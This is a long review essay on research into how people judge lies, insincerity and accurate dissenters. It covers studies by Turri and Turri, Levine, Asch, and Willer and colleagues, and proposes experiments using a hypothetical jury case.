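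The alternative is to let participants find out for themselves. In *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, children chose between two jars when a majority of informants favoured one and a single ball was evidence for the other. If the ball belonged to another informant, the children sided with the majority by odds of about 2.6 to 1. If it was their own, they split about evenly. Whether the majority had gathered its evidence independently made no detectable difference, much as in the experiments on adults. First-hand evidence is a stronger way to vary the truth than testimony, but participants may misread it. For example, a film of the street might leave some unsure whether the lamp was on.

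Either way, the experimenter should check by asking about the lamp, not about whether the juror's statement was "true", because people may use that word differently depending on what they think the speaker intended.

Participants also need to belong to the group in question. When someone reads a story about a juror who contradicts the other jurors, the juror isn't contradicting the reader. A small effect of dissent might only mean that the reader has no stake in what the jury believes. Researchers can put participants in a real group. They can also choose a topic that already divides people, so that the same false statement agrees with one group's beliefs and contradicts another's.

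Velutharambath and colleagues show how to find such topics. They picked 50 questions from a set written to test the accuracy of language models, such as whether eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and 151 people rated their belief in each answer from 1 to 5. Each question received a score

S = [0.8 × (n₅ − n₁) + 0.2 × (n₄,₅ − n₁,₂)] / N,

where N is the number of respondents, n₅ is the number who answered 5, and n₄,₅ is the number who answered 4 or 5. A score near zero means that the two sides balance, and the researchers kept the 30 most divided questions. However, a question to which everybody answered 3 would also score zero, so it is wise to look at the answers themselves. People who already disagree may also differ in other ways, such as education, which random assignment would have evened out.

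In the main part of that study, 164 people wrote a total of 1,031 arguments for assigned statements, some true and some false, and only afterwards reported whether they believed the statements. In 643 cases they did not, counting those who chose the middle of the scale. An experimenter could use these texts to vary truth and sincerity separately. But the writers were more confident that their arguments were persuasive when they believed the statement, and if they were right, readers might prefer the sincere arguments only because they were better. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving every speaker the same words.

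### What to measure

Asking participants whether the speaker lied is the easiest measure but probably the worst for this purpose. Most people wouldn't call a sincere dissenter a liar even if she infuriated them, so the question misses much of the anger the test is meant to measure. The answers also depend on vocabulary. *Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020) found that for the Indonesian word *bohong*, the falsity of the statement matters more than what the speaker believes, whereas English speakers put the speaker's belief first. This difference in usage doesn't show that Indonesians and Americans resent different things. Researchers also disagree about whether participants answer from the speaker's point of view. Another warning sign is that the answers change when the experimenter rewords the options but keeps the story the same.

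Blame is closer to the reaction in question, but the wording of the question can determine the answer. Participants in *Communication and deniability* rated from 1 to 6 how much they would blame the speaker "for misleading you". That suited an experiment about speakers who deny what they had implied. In the jury experiment, participants who know that the dissenter was right would have to answer "not at all" even if they can't stand her, because she misled nobody. If every true statement scores 1 for blame while ratings of anger or dislike vary, the blame question is badly worded. Asking participants how angry they are, without suggesting a reason, is better.

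Punishment is more convincing evidence of aversion if participants have to pay for it. In *Nudging enforcers*, 1,240 Americans could punish real people who had lied in an earlier game. Before deciding, some learned what other participants had done, or what others considered right. An experiment on aversion has to keep such information the same for everyone, or participants may punish because they think people expect them to. Some may also punish out of spite, or to finish with more money than the speaker. These participants will punish even the sincere juror who says something true that everyone believes. If hardly anyone punishes, the price may be too high for the experiment to detect mild resentment.

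The experimenter can also let participants choose whom to ask for information next. This is a real decision, especially if they earn money for correct answers. But it measures whom they rely on, which may have little to do with whom they resent. Participants may stop consulting an honest juror who was wrong about the lamp but still like her, or they may consult an expert they detest. If choices change while ratings of anger don't, the experiment has probably measured trust in the speaker's competence. An experimenter should therefore use at least two measures, including one in which participants' choices can cost them money.

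An audience can also affect how people answer. According to *What Makes Children Defy Majorities?*, research on conformity finds that a majority has more influence when it is unanimous, when the task is new or ambiguous, and when people answer in public. A participant who condemns the dissenter in front of the other jurors may be trying to stay on good terms with them. If dissent adds 3 points to condemnation in public but only 1 in private, 2 of those points depend on the audience. Private answers can also be insincere, because people sometimes use an anonymous survey to show loyalty to their side.

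### The nearest existing experiments

No published study appears to have varied truth, agreement and sincerity independently. The closest design is from 1981, when the linguists Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories covering every combination of three features: whether a character's statement is false, whether the character believes it is false, and whether the character intends to deceive. As Adha recounts in his dissertation, 67 speakers of American English judged whether the character in each story had lied. The character's belief that the statement was false affected their judgments most, followed by the intention to deceive and then by whether the statement was actually false.

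Shared belief was not one of the features, but the scoring included it by accident. Respondents also said how sure they were that other people would agree with their answer, and Coleman and Kay combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 7. The score therefore mixes what respondents thought with what they expected others to think.

Each combination also had its own story, so the stories differed in more than the three features. In Adha's version, two of the stories are meant to differ only in whether the statement is true. But in one, a nurse confuses two charts and tells a doctor that a patient is due to have his appendix out, when he is there for his tonsils. In the other, a man truthfully says who moved a chess piece. If people blamed the nurse more, it could well be because her mistake might lead to the wrong operation.

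Following Coleman and Kay, Adha excluded respondents who misjudged either the plainest lie or the plainest non-lie, which left 102 of 120. That removes people who weren't paying attention, but it also guarantees the expected answer for two of the eight stories.

*Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (Huttunen and Lewandowsky, 2026) fully crosses three factors, but they are not the ones needed here. In four experiments with a total of 1,537 participants, people adopted the outlook of someone who equates honesty either with sincerity or with accuracy. They then read about an imaginary politician who either respected or violated democratic norms, and who either told the truth or lied. Participants who adopted the sincerity outlook tolerated violations more, and lying reduced tolerance. But the politician lied by fabricating data, so his false statements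 were always insincere too, and the experiments did not vary what most people believed. The politician also always shared the outlook that the participant had adopted, so it is hard to say whether participants were applying their own standard or responding to his manner.

The evidence therefore has to come from experiments that each cover part of the table. Some vary falsity and insincerity, and others set an accurate dissenter against a mistaken majority. If one experiment found that falsity adds 1 point when speakers agree with the group, and another found that dissent adds 3 when speakers are right, one could predict that a false dissenter would score 5. Everyday cases can't separate the two effects, but they include many false dissenters, so they could test this prediction. This works only if the experiments use the same scale and similar topics. Lie labels, punishments and choices between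 jars have no common unit, so one can compare the direction of their results but not the sizes.

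## What people call a lie and what they blame

One of the jurors in the earlier example believes that memory works like a video camera but denies it to get a friend acquitted. What he says is true. If the other jurors found out, they might not call him a liar, and they might be less angry because he happened to be right. Researchers have studied what people call a lie far more closely than how angry it makes them. Both matter here, because people should be easier on him than on an ordinary liar if they dislike falsity, but not if they dislike insincerity.

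### True statements meant to deceive

In *The Truth about Lying* (2015), Turri and Turri tested such a case with a story much like Sartre's. Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is, because she has exposed government corruption. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house. In one version, he tries to protect her by saying she is at the grocery store, and she turns out to be there. In another, he tells the agents what he believes, which is false. Each of 170 Americans read one version and said whether Jacob had lied or, in some cases, whether he had told the truth. When he meant to deceive but said something true, 78% judged that he had lied, compared with 8% when he was sincere but wrong.

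The traditional definition of lying predicts this result, but Turri and Turri suspected that the question had produced it. Someone who thought that Jacob had tried to lie and failed couldn't say so with a yes or a no, and a "no" might sound like an excuse for him. Participants might also have answered from Jacob's point of view, since he thought he was lying. In a further experiment, 80 people therefore chose whether Jacob had tried to lie and succeeded, or had tried to lie and wrongly thought he had succeeded. When his statement was false, 36 out of 40 said that he had lied, compared with 4 out of 40 when it was true. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

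Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *Lying despite telling the truth*, replied that these results also fit the traditional definition, if one considers how people interpret odd questions. By that definition, Jacob lied as soon as he said what he believed to be false, so it makes little sense to ask whether he only thinks he lied. Participants may have taken the question to be whether Jacob had managed to say something false. When the answer options already stated that his words had turned out to be true, 72% of participants in one version of the test and 81% in another said he had lied. The original format also gave a strange result for promises. When participants read about a man who makes a promise, tries to keep it and can't, most answered that he had tried and failed to make a promise, although he had obviously made one.

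Turri and Turri defended their view with five more experiments in *Lying, Fast and Slow*. In one story, Karen's neighbour asks whether her children swam in his pool while he was away. Karen thinks they did and says they didn't, and by accident she is right. When the options were that she lied or didn't lie, 67% said she lied. When the options were that she thinks she lied and did, or thinks she lied but didn't, only 26% said she did. When the children really had used the pool, 95% said she lied, whichever set of options they were given. Turri and Turri argue that the shorter options encourage people to adopt Karen's perspective, which inflates the number who call a true statement a lie. They took the longer options from explanations that earlier participants had given in their own words, so at least some people draw this distinction without prompting.

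Later experiments with the pool story count against this defence. In one, half of the 300 participants read an instruction to answer from their own perspective, using all the facts in the story. With or without this instruction, 73% said that Karen had lied. In another, participants chose between the longer options and then classified their answer, or guessed how a researcher would classify it. Of those who chose "thinks she lied but did not actually lie", 58% said this meant that Karen did lie. Finally, 82% of 150 people preferred the statement that Karen lied although her words were true to the statement that her words were true, so she didn't lie.

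So most English-speaking adults don't think a lie has to be false. But *Lying, Fast and Slow* shows that people are still more likely to call a statement a lie when it is false. In every case below, the speaker believes her statement is false and means to deceive.

| What participants did | Called it a lie when it was true | Called it a lie when it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Judged as quickly as possible whether she lied | 59% | 90% |
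| Judged after at least 30 seconds' thought | 58% | 94% |
| Chose between "lied" and "didn't lie" | 67% | 95% |
| Chose between "thinks she lied and did" and "thinks she lied but didn't" | 26% | 95% |
| Described her statement in one word of their own | 20% | 58% |

The fourth row has the flaw that Wiegmann and his co-authors pointed out. The last row is also doubtful, because the story explicitly described the statement as "true" or "false", and "true" is a natural word for a true statement. The first three rows are harder to dismiss, and in them falsity has an effect of about 30 percentage points.

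Two other findings are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants took about 1.5 seconds to judge true statements and 1.3 seconds to judge false ones, but people might hesitate over any unusual case. Most participants who read that a speaker was "lying" when she said her colleague was in the board room concluded that he wasn't there, but this is a sensible conclusion even if lies can be true, because liars usually know the facts.

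Turri and Turri now think the evidence best supports the modest view that "lie" is a prototype concept. People have a typical lie in mind, which is false, insincere and meant to deceive, and they apply the word to whatever resembles it closely enough. Similarly, most people think of birds as flying, though they know that penguins are birds. Jacob's statement would then be an atypical lie, as a penguin is an atypical bird. People may instead have two concepts of lying and switch between them. On either view, when adults judge whether someone lied, their answer mostly reflects whether they think the speaker was insincere. Whether the statement is true also affects their answer somewhat, but they hardly ever call a sincere speaker who is wrong a liar.

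### When an honest mistake counts as a lie

In a 1990 study that Turri and Turri discuss, Strichartz and Burton found that children from about four to seven judge whether someone has lied almost entirely by whether the statement is true. They therefore say that an honestly mistaken person has lied but that Jacob hasn't. By about ten, children have begun to consider what the speaker believes, and for adults this usually outweighs the facts. Even adults find the choice awkward. One told the researchers, "I could have answered some of those stories the other way."

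Small children may not know what falsity is, so we can't assume that people begin by objecting to falsity and only later learn to object to insincerity. A child who corrects or ignores people who say wrong things might only be treating them as useless. Mascaro and Morin (2015) point out in *Epistemology for Beginners* that monkeys also stop responding to a companion who gives misleading alarm calls, which doesn't require them to think of the calls as false. Treating a statement as false goes further than treating it as useless, because it means concluding that the opposite is true.

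Mascaro and Morin used this difference in a hiding game. An experimenter pretended to hide a coin in one of two boxes, and a puppet said which box it was in. The experimenter then said this was not true and asked where the coin was. A child who ignored the puppet would have had to guess. Of 32 three-year-olds, 23 chose the other box. Another group did as well or better when the experimenter said the puppet was "mistaken", and nearly as well when the puppet had only believed something and said nothing. Four-year-olds could usually reason correctly about an elephant who wrongly thought that a frog was wrong.

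When a puppet said where a coin was and the experimenter said that this wasn't true, 10 out of 13 two-year-olds still followed the puppet. But when the experimenter told them directly that the coin was not in the red box, 11 out of 13 chose the other one, so they may not have understood the word "true". In other experiments, older children also follow false advice, sometimes from the same informant for ten rounds in a row. Mascaro and Morin think that these older children understand falsity but seldom suspect it, because they trust people.

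By age three, then, children understand falsity well enough to object to it. This doesn't mean they track truth in the sense of responding to evidence about the world. The coin stayed in a bag under the table, so the children had only the experimenter's word, which they believed over the puppet's.

A child who calls an honest mistake a lie may still care about sincerity. Turri and Turri mention that children tend to assume that others know whatever they themselves know. A child who assumes this will think that anyone who says something false is doing it knowingly. She may already have something like the adult idea of a lie but be bad at working out what the speaker believes. Adults are better at this, but they could make the same mistake about beliefs that everyone around them shares.

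Some adults also call honest mistakes lies. *Are false implicatures lies?* (Weissman and Terkourafi, 2018) cites work by Danziger with speakers of Mopan Maya, a language of Belize and Guatemala. When someone in a story accidentally said something false, her Mopan participants treated it as a lie and her American participants didn't. This goes further than the Indonesian results described earlier, in which falsity mattered more than it does in English. Hardin found another kind of difference among Spanish speakers in eastern Ecuador, who regarded some statements as merely polite that English speakers considered deceptive.

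These differences could be in vocabulary or in moral judgment. Weissman and Terkourafi suggest that calling someone a liar is a moral judgment in every culture. If so, Mopan speakers would blame people for honest mistakes, and their aversion would be closer to a dislike of falsity itself. But if their word for a lie means little more than "untruth", they may be as forgiving of honest mistakes as anyone else. To find out, researchers would have to observe how Mopan speakers treat people who make such mistakes.

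### Misleading without lying

People can also blame someone for deceiving with true words without calling it a lie. Weissman and Terkourafi use the story of a captain who records in the ship's log that the mate is drunk. In revenge, the mate writes a few days later that the captain is not drunk today. This is true, but it implies that the captain is usually drunk. Philosophers disagree about whether the mate has lied. Weissman and Terkourafi asked ordinary people about many kinds of implied falsehood, and the participants strongly considered only a couple of them lies. People probably wouldn't say the lawyer lied either, when the lawyer truthfully describes the witness's consistent story so that jurors will keep trusting her memory.

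A speaker who misleads people without lying might still be blamed. Turri and Turri argue in their 2015 paper that people care whether a politician lied mainly because they care whether he was dishonest. Their examples are Bill Clinton's statements about Monica Lewinsky and Toronto mayor Rob Ford's about crack cocaine. They say these statements were misleading but not lies, and that the public was hardly more forgiving on learning this. But people were also angry about the affair and the drugs, so the examples don't show how much of the outrage was about the deception. To find out, a study would have to keep the conduct the same and vary what the speaker says about it.

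### Lies that people approve of

*Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, by Jensen, Levine and colleagues, summarises an experiment by Levine and Schweitzer (2014). Participants judged someone who had either lied or told the truth in a game for money. In some versions, the speaker's choice earned the speaker $2 and a partner nothing. In others, it earned the speaker $1.75 and the partner $1. The average moral ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

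| | Told the truth | Lied |
|---|---|---|
| Partner gained | 5.59 | 4.80 |
| Partner got nothing | 4.31 | 3.16 |

Lying lowered the rating by 0.79 points when it helped the partner and by 1.15 when it didn't, or 0.97 on average. Leaving the partner with nothing lowered it by 1.28 for truth-tellers and 1.64 for liars, or 1.46 on average. The partner's outcome therefore affected the rating about one and a half times as much as lying did, and people rated a helpful liar higher than a truth-teller who left the partner with nothing. Some of the outcome's effect may be a reaction to greed, because the speaker earned 25 cents more whenever the partner got nothing.

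Levine found, as Jensen and her co-authors also report, that in everyday cases most people think a lie is ethical when it spares the listener unnecessary harm. This means that the truth would hurt at the time and the listener could not do anything useful with it. He may have dementia, be drunk, be in shock or grieving, or hear the truth too late to act on it. When both conditions held, 67% of participants in one experiment said that lying was more ethical than telling the truth. When the truth hurt but was useful, 89% preferred the truth.

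Speakers and onlookers make these judgments, and so do the people being lied to. If the aversion to being deceived were simply an aversion to holding false beliefs, people would not make such exceptions, since the lies they approve of also give the listener a false belief.

Levine's results also count against Nietzsche's view that people object only to harm. When the truth would neither hurt nor be of any use, 81% considered telling it more ethical than lying. They apparently mind lying even when little is at stake. The experiment gave them no particular reason to expect a pointless lie to do damage later, for instance to trust, though they may have suspected it would.

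### Lies from friends and from strangers

The damage a lie does may depend on who tells it. In *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, Vainapel, Shani and Shalvi (2021) asked students to imagine playing a dice game with a close friend or a stranger. The partner rolls a die three times in private and has to report the first roll. The partner receives the reported number in dollars, and the participant receives $6 minus that amount. If the partner first rolls a 3 but reports a 5, the lie takes $2 from the participant.

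When the participants saw only the reports and had no evidence about the roll, they were much more suspicious of strangers than of friends. If the partner reported a 6, 35% of those who imagined a stranger thought he had rolled something else, compared with 8% of those who imagined a friend.

In a second experiment, participants saw the actual first and second rolls, so they knew when the partner had lied, and they considered friends and strangers equally dishonest. Vainapel and her co-authors also asked them to guess the third roll. People find it easier to cheat in this game when a later roll shows the number they would like to report, and observers seem to know this. Participants who imagined a stranger were more likely than those who imagined a friend to guess that the third roll had provided this kind of excuse. The difference appeared only when the second roll hadn't already provided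 one, and it was barely significant among 67 students responding to an imaginary situation.

Vainapel and her co-authors take this to mean that people expect more of friends and are reluctant to excuse them. They cite earlier research in which people found selfish lies less acceptable from friends than from strangers. This makes sense if people are sensitive to lies because lies expose bad partners, since a friend's lie threatens a relationship that the listener depends on.

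False reports that were three away from the true roll got an average dishonesty rating of 4.96 out of 7, and those that were one away got 4.41. The larger lie also took $3 from the participant instead of $1, so the higher rating isn't clear evidence that people dislike falsity more as the error grows. Ratings were about a quarter of a point lower when the reported number had come up on the second roll. That roll didn't change whether the report was true or how much money the participant lost, so it could only have affected how people saw the partner's state of mind, perhaps because he seemed to be bending a rule instead of inventing a number.

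### Why people still call honesty the best policy

People who approve of so many lies still list honesty as the value most important to them, and in public they often say that lying is never acceptable. Jensen and her co-authors think this isn't a contradiction, because people may believe that some lies are right and still not want anyone to decide which ones.

They first tested this with a man who is about to give an important presentation in an ugly suit and asks a colleague how he looks. If he had no other suit to change into, 55% of participants said that the colleague should lie. If he had one, 78% said that the colleague should tell the truth. 44% of participants gave different answers in the two situations. A separate group considered a colleague who doesn't know whether there is another suit. Only 29% of them said that the colleague should find out before answering, though one would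 expect about 44%, and 58% said that the colleague should simply tell the truth.

In the next experiment, a speaker flipped a digital coin and reported the result. One report would earn another person a dollar and the other would cost that person a dollar. The truth was equally likely to help or harm, and the speaker could find out which before reporting. Participants rated a speaker who told the truth without finding out as slightly more moral than one who chose to find out (4.37 versus 4.06 out of 7).

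They also trusted him more when money was at stake. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, received advice from the speaker, who knew the amount, and could revise their guess. A final guess within a dollar of the right amount earned a bonus. On average, they moved 68% of the way towards the advice of a speaker who hadn't looked at the consequences, and 52% of the way towards that of one who had. Someone who had guessed $10 and heard $20 would have ended up at $16.80 with the first speaker and $15.20 with the second. Nobody had yet seen either speaker lie, so the second speaker's curiosity about the consequences was enough to reduce their trust in him somewhat.

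Jensen and her co-authors propose that people consider harmful lies so much worse than anything else that they would rather forgo the helpful ones. Levine and Schweitzer's ratings give a rough idea of the trade-off. Replacing a harmful truth with a helpful lie raises the rating by 4.80 − 4.31 = 0.49. Replacing a helpful truth with a harmful lie lowers it by 5.59 − 3.16 = 2.43, so one harmful lie cancels out about five helpful ones.

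Whether it is better to look then depends on what lookers do. In another version of the coin game, participants estimated that a looker would lie 48% of the time when a lie would help, and 25% of the time when it would harm. If the two situations are equally common, the comparison is between

0.48 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24 gained and 0.25 × 2.43 ≈ 0.61 lost,

so the strict rule wins easily. But when Jensen and her co-authors had people actually play the game, the lookers told helpful lies 45% of the time and a harmful lie in only one case out of 78. With these figures the gain is about 0.22 and the loss about 0.03, and looking is better. The ratings come from a game with different payoffs, so the exact numbers mean little, but they suggest that people favour the rule largely because they overestimate how badly others would use their discretion. In this game the speaker had no money of his own at stake.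 Where lying pays, their suspicion may be more accurate.

The participants may have been thinking more about the speaker's character than about the coin game. Their moral ratings correlated with how likely they thought he was to tell harmful lies elsewhere, but not detectably with their estimates for the game itself. However, people who disliked the speaker for some other reason might also have assumed the worst of him. Jensen and her co-authors therefore ran an experiment in which some speakers could look but commit in advance to a choice that ruled out harmful lies. The preference for speakers who didn't look became weaker, which supports the explanation based on character.

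Saying that one is strict about lying also improves a person's reputation, even if the person lies. Huppert and colleagues (2023), in work the same paper describes, found that people were more willing to trust and vote for someone who said lying is never acceptable than for someone who said it sometimes is, even when both lied. Speakers seem to anticipate this, because they take the absolute position more often in public than in private. Most people don't follow the strict rule themselves. When looking was the default in the coin game, 154 of 189 players looked, although other participants rated lookers as less moral.

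People therefore rate honesty highly in surveys partly because they want others to be honest and partly because praising honesty benefits them. Their ratings are a poor guide to how they will react to a particular lie, and a worse one to how they will react to a sincere statement that is false.

### What is left of truth and shared belief

None of these researchers varied what the participants' own group believed, so they could not measure the effect of dissent. But in some of their cases dissent was impossible, because when someone rolls a die in private, nobody else has a belief about the result for him to contradict. Participants still called the false reports lies and judged the larger ones more harshly. People can evidently object to a lie that contradicts no shared belief about the facts. The only shared belief that might be at stake is that people should report their rolls honestly,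 which is a rule about conduct rather than a belief about the die.

The hypothesis that people are averse to falsity itself explains the results only a little better. Adults are more likely to call a statement a lie if it is false, but mostly when the speaker is insincere. In the experiments on approval and trust, the lies were both false and insincere, so those experiments can't show which of the two people minded. Jacob's intentions are the same whether or not Mary is at the grocery store, so asking participants how much they blamed him could separate the two, but Turri and Turri asked only how to describe what he did. Insincerity and harm explain more of these results than falsity or dissent do, without assuming that people have checked the facts.

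Shared belief could still determine whom people accuse of lying, since listeners usually have to guess whether a speaker is sincere. The students in the dice game were more than four times as likely to suspect a stranger who reported a 6 as a friend who did. Similarly, a juror who is sure that memory works like a recording may decide that a friend who denies it is confused but that a stranger who denies it is lying.

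## How people treat an accurate dissenter

A juror who correctly says that memory doesn't work like a video camera may be unpopular because the other jurors take her disagreement as evidence that she is wrong, or because they resent being contradicted, whether or not she is right. If they learn that she does research on memory, only those who merely thought she was mistaken have a reason to warm to her. However, experiments on dissent mostly measure whom people agree with or believe, and seldom whom they resent.

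### In the dissenter's position

The best-known experiments make the participant the dissenter. In *Effects of Group Pressure upon the Modification and Distortion of Judgments*, Asch (1952) studied what makes people resist or yield to a group they can see is wrong. His participants said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn.

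According to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), 123 of Asch's participants gave wrong answers on an average of 36.8% of the trials in which the rest of the group answered wrongly. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus. Those who were not paid for accuracy were wrong 33% of the time when the five confederates were wrong, and almost never when the confederates were right.

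Asch also interviewed his participants. Knowt's *Asch*, a set of study notes on his 1956 monograph, reports that 70% of them had doubted themselves. A few of those who yielded saw the lines as the group described them. Some assumed the majority was right, while others knew it was wrong but didn't want to stand out. Those who yielded remembered far fewer errors than they had made, so their explanations may also be unreliable.

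Some participants deferred because they took the majority's disagreement as evidence that they themselves were wrong. Others knew the majority was wrong but went along because they expected the others to take offence if they disagreed. The majority were confederates with no opinions of their own to defend, so the experiment shows what dissenters fear but not how a real group would have treated them.

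Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished *informational influence*, which is agreeing with others because they may know better, from *normative influence*, which is agreeing to win their approval. Paying for correct answers helps to tell the two apart, because it gives people who agree only to avoid embarrassment a reason to speak up, while those who think the group is right will still agree with it. Franzen and Mader paid about half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and the error rate was 25% with payment and 33% without. About a quarter of the unpaid group's wrong answers therefore seem to have been insincere, unless the money made people look more carefully. A larger reward might have eliminated more of them.

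In an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader describe, 90 people took tests of eyewitness identification. The chance of winning $20 roughly halved conformity when the test was easy but increased it when the test was hard. This would fit if people follow a group on hard questions because it may be right, and on easy ones to avoid conflict. The sample was small, but by the same reasoning, most jurors who side with the majority about memory, which is a hard question, probably believe what they say.

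The participants in Bern also answered five political questions that have no correct answer. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Normative influence may not be the only cause, because a student who had hardly thought about trade unions might have taken the others' answers as a sign that there were good reasons for them.

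### Children who watch someone dissent

In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) had three- and four-year-olds watch films in which a voice asked four women to point to, for instance, "the modi" among three unfamiliar objects. Three women pointed to one object and the fourth to another. The children chose the majority's object about two thirds of the time, twice as often as they would have by guessing.

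Then two of the majority left. The remaining member and the dissenter gave different names for new objects, and the children decided whom to ask, whose name to accept and who was better at naming things. They favoured the woman from the majority on about 7 of 11 questions, where guessing would have given 5.5. A second experiment tested whether the children had simply paid more attention to the object with three hands pointing at it. The results hardly changed when the majority was two women and the dissenter pointed with both hands.

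The children's preference for a member of the majority over the dissenter was modest, but it persisted when there was no longer a majority in the room. The children weren't necessarily punishing someone for being right. A word means what people use it to mean, so a speaker whom three others contradict about the word "modi" has probably got it wrong. The same reasoning doesn't apply to claims about how memory works, because that doesn't depend on what people say. Corriveau and her co-authors also leave open whether the children considered the dissenter less reliable or just found her less appealing. They suggest testing whether children also avoid a dissenter when sharing or helping, where her knowledge of words doesn't matter.

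The following year, two of the same researchers tested children who could see for themselves that the majority was wrong. In Corriveau and Harris's *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments* (2010), 80 three- and four-year-olds picked the longest of three lines. On their own, they were always right. After watching three women on film all point to a shorter line, the children agreed with them on 19% to 29% of trials, depending on the children's age and the experiment.

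In the second experiment, each child then had to build a bridge so that a toy rabbit could bring her the sticker she liked best. Only the longest strip would reach across. Of the 40 children, 22 had agreed with the women at least once, but every child chose the longest strip every time. Corriveau and Harris call the children's earlier agreement "respectful deference". Seeing the real strips and the gap may have made the choice easier, but the children had chosen correctly from pictures before the women gave their opinion.

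Most children also said that the women were "not very good" at telling which line was big. Four-year-olds said this of 2.65 of the three women on average. The children therefore judged the majority by what they had seen, even though no one else had contradicted the women. Children who had deferred were less critical, and were more likely to misremember the women's answers as correct. Going along with an error may make people more forgiving of it, or the children who deferred may have respected the women more to begin with.

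### When children side with the dissenter

In the experiments with the modi, the children knew nothing about the dissenter except that she dissented. Einav (2014), in *Does the Majority Always Know Best?*, gave 103 children aged four to six more information about the dissenter. Four puppets looked at a hidden drawing that could have been either of two things with the same shape, such as a ball or an orange. Three gave one answer and the fourth gave the other. In one version, the fourth puppet had made the drawing himself. In the other, the experimenter's brother had made it, and the puppet only took it out of the envelope.

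The children sided with the majority about 75% of the time when the brother was the artist, but only 25% of the time when the dissenting puppet was. Half of the six-year-olds explained their choice mainly by saying that the puppet had drawn the picture. The four-year-olds also trusted the puppet when it was the artist, but they had no clear preference for the majority when the brother was.

If the children had objected to dissent as such, the artist should have been as unpopular as the puppet with the envelope, because both contradicted the same number of others. The experiment therefore separates the two explanations, and it favours the one that treats dissent as evidence. But the case is unusually easy, because an artist decides what his drawing is meant to be, whereas a memory researcher can still be wrong about memory. The children also had no group of their own to defend, since the artist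 contradicted only the other puppets.

A record of accuracy can also help a dissenter. In *Children's selective trust* by Sampaio, Harris and Barros (2019), three- to five-year-olds watched two adults name unfamiliar animals while a teacher judged whether they were right. Afterwards, the children were more likely to believe the adult who had mostly been right than three strangers who agreed with one another. In a second experiment, one adult named the animals confidently but nobody confirmed the names, and the children preferred the majority to him. An accurate dissenter may therefore need someone to confirm her accuracy. However, the children in the first experiment might have been responding to the teacher's approval, a social signal, rather than to the adult's record.

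Children seem to give a majority more weight than its evidence deserves. In *Can Children Balance Majority Size with Information Quality in Learning about Preferences?*, Buchsbaum, Gelpí and colleagues had paper dolls recommend one of two boxes. Some dolls had looked inside, and others were only repeating what they had heard. When the groups were the same size, four- and five-year-olds preferred the box that the better-informed group recommended. When the better-informed group was smaller, the children leaned towards the larger group's choice, more than adults did and more than predicted by a mathematical model that counted only the independent observations behind each recommendation.

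Better information about the dolls can't explain this excess. The children may have assumed that a large group must know something, so the excess doesn't show that they were offended by the minority.

### Criticising the dissenter in public

Adults who attack a dissenter may privately share her doubts. In 1978, shortly before more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones killed themselves in Guyana, Christine Miller argued against the plan in front of the congregation, and many people criticised her. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) point out that nobody will ever know whether her critics believed in the plan or were hiding doubts of their own. They designed experiments that could distinguish between the two.

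In the first experiment, 51 students at computers tasted three non-alcoholic wines and graded them from A to F. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and wine C was the same wine with vinegar added. Each student saw the grades of four other tasters, whom the experimenters had invented. All four praised wine A, gave B a C or a D, and on average graded B below C. After the student had answered, a fifth invented taster correctly gave A and B the same grade. The students then graded one another's ability to judge wine, half of them anonymously and half in front of the group. To make them worry about how they looked, the experimenters had told them to expect a face-to-face discussion.

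In a second experiment, 60 students judged a deliberately nonsensical essay that carried the name of a fictitious Harvard professor. Four invented readers praised it, and a fifth gave it low grades. Students who graded the essay in public gave it an average of 2.73 on a scale where an A is worth 4, compared with 1.56 among another 16 students who graded it privately, without seeing anyone else's opinion.

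In both experiments, the students who had gone along with the majority treated the accurate dissenter differently in public than in private.

| Students | When they graded the others in private | When they graded the others in public |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the majority about the wine | Dissenter higher than the majority | Majority higher than the dissenter |
| Did not agree about the wine | Dissenter higher | Dissenter higher |
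| Agreed with the majority about the essay | About the same | Majority higher |
| Did not agree about the essay | Dissenter higher | Dissenter higher, by a wider margin |

The experimenters randomly assigned the students to grade the dissenter in private or in public, and told them which only after they had judged the wines. If the majority had convinced the students that wine B was bad, they should have marked the dissenter down in private as well. Willer and his co-authors conclude that the students criticised the dissenter to make their own agreement look sincere. The students may also just have wanted to be consistent, since they could hardly praise someone for grading wine B highly after publicly giving it a low grade themselves. On either explanation, their public criticism didn't express what they thought.

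The private grades give little sign that people resent someone who is right when the group is wrong, and they are the closest thing in this research to a test of it. The students who had agreed about the wine rated the dissenter above people who shared their own stated opinion. Some may have been admiring the dissenter's courage. The result also rests on only 27 students, about 13 in each condition, who rated wine B below wine A. Some of them probably preferred A by their own taste rather than conforming, since another 11 students rated B above A although the two wines were identical.

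Conformity also has limits. In a pilot with 18 students, the invented tasters rated the wine containing vinegar highly and wine B very low. The students still rated B well above the wine with vinegar. Willer and his colleagues suggest that people may have to be somewhat unsure of the facts before mild pressure will make them conform, let alone criticise others for not conforming.

A juror who has publicly agreed that memory works like a video camera, but privately doubts it, might therefore be among the dissenter's loudest critics. The dissenter would have trouble recognising that this critic shares the doubt. In a third experiment by Willer and his co-authors, participants took criticism of a dissenter as a sign that the critic sincerely held the group's belief. A researcher who records only what people say in front of others would make the same mistake and overestimate how many of them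 resent dissent.

### Agreement that rests on one source

People who sincerely try to use dissent as evidence can still treat a dissenter unfairly, because they misjudge how much the majority knows. In the first experiment of *The Illusion of Consensus*, two groups of participants read four invented news articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts for one group and the same expert for the other. A third group read only one article on each side.

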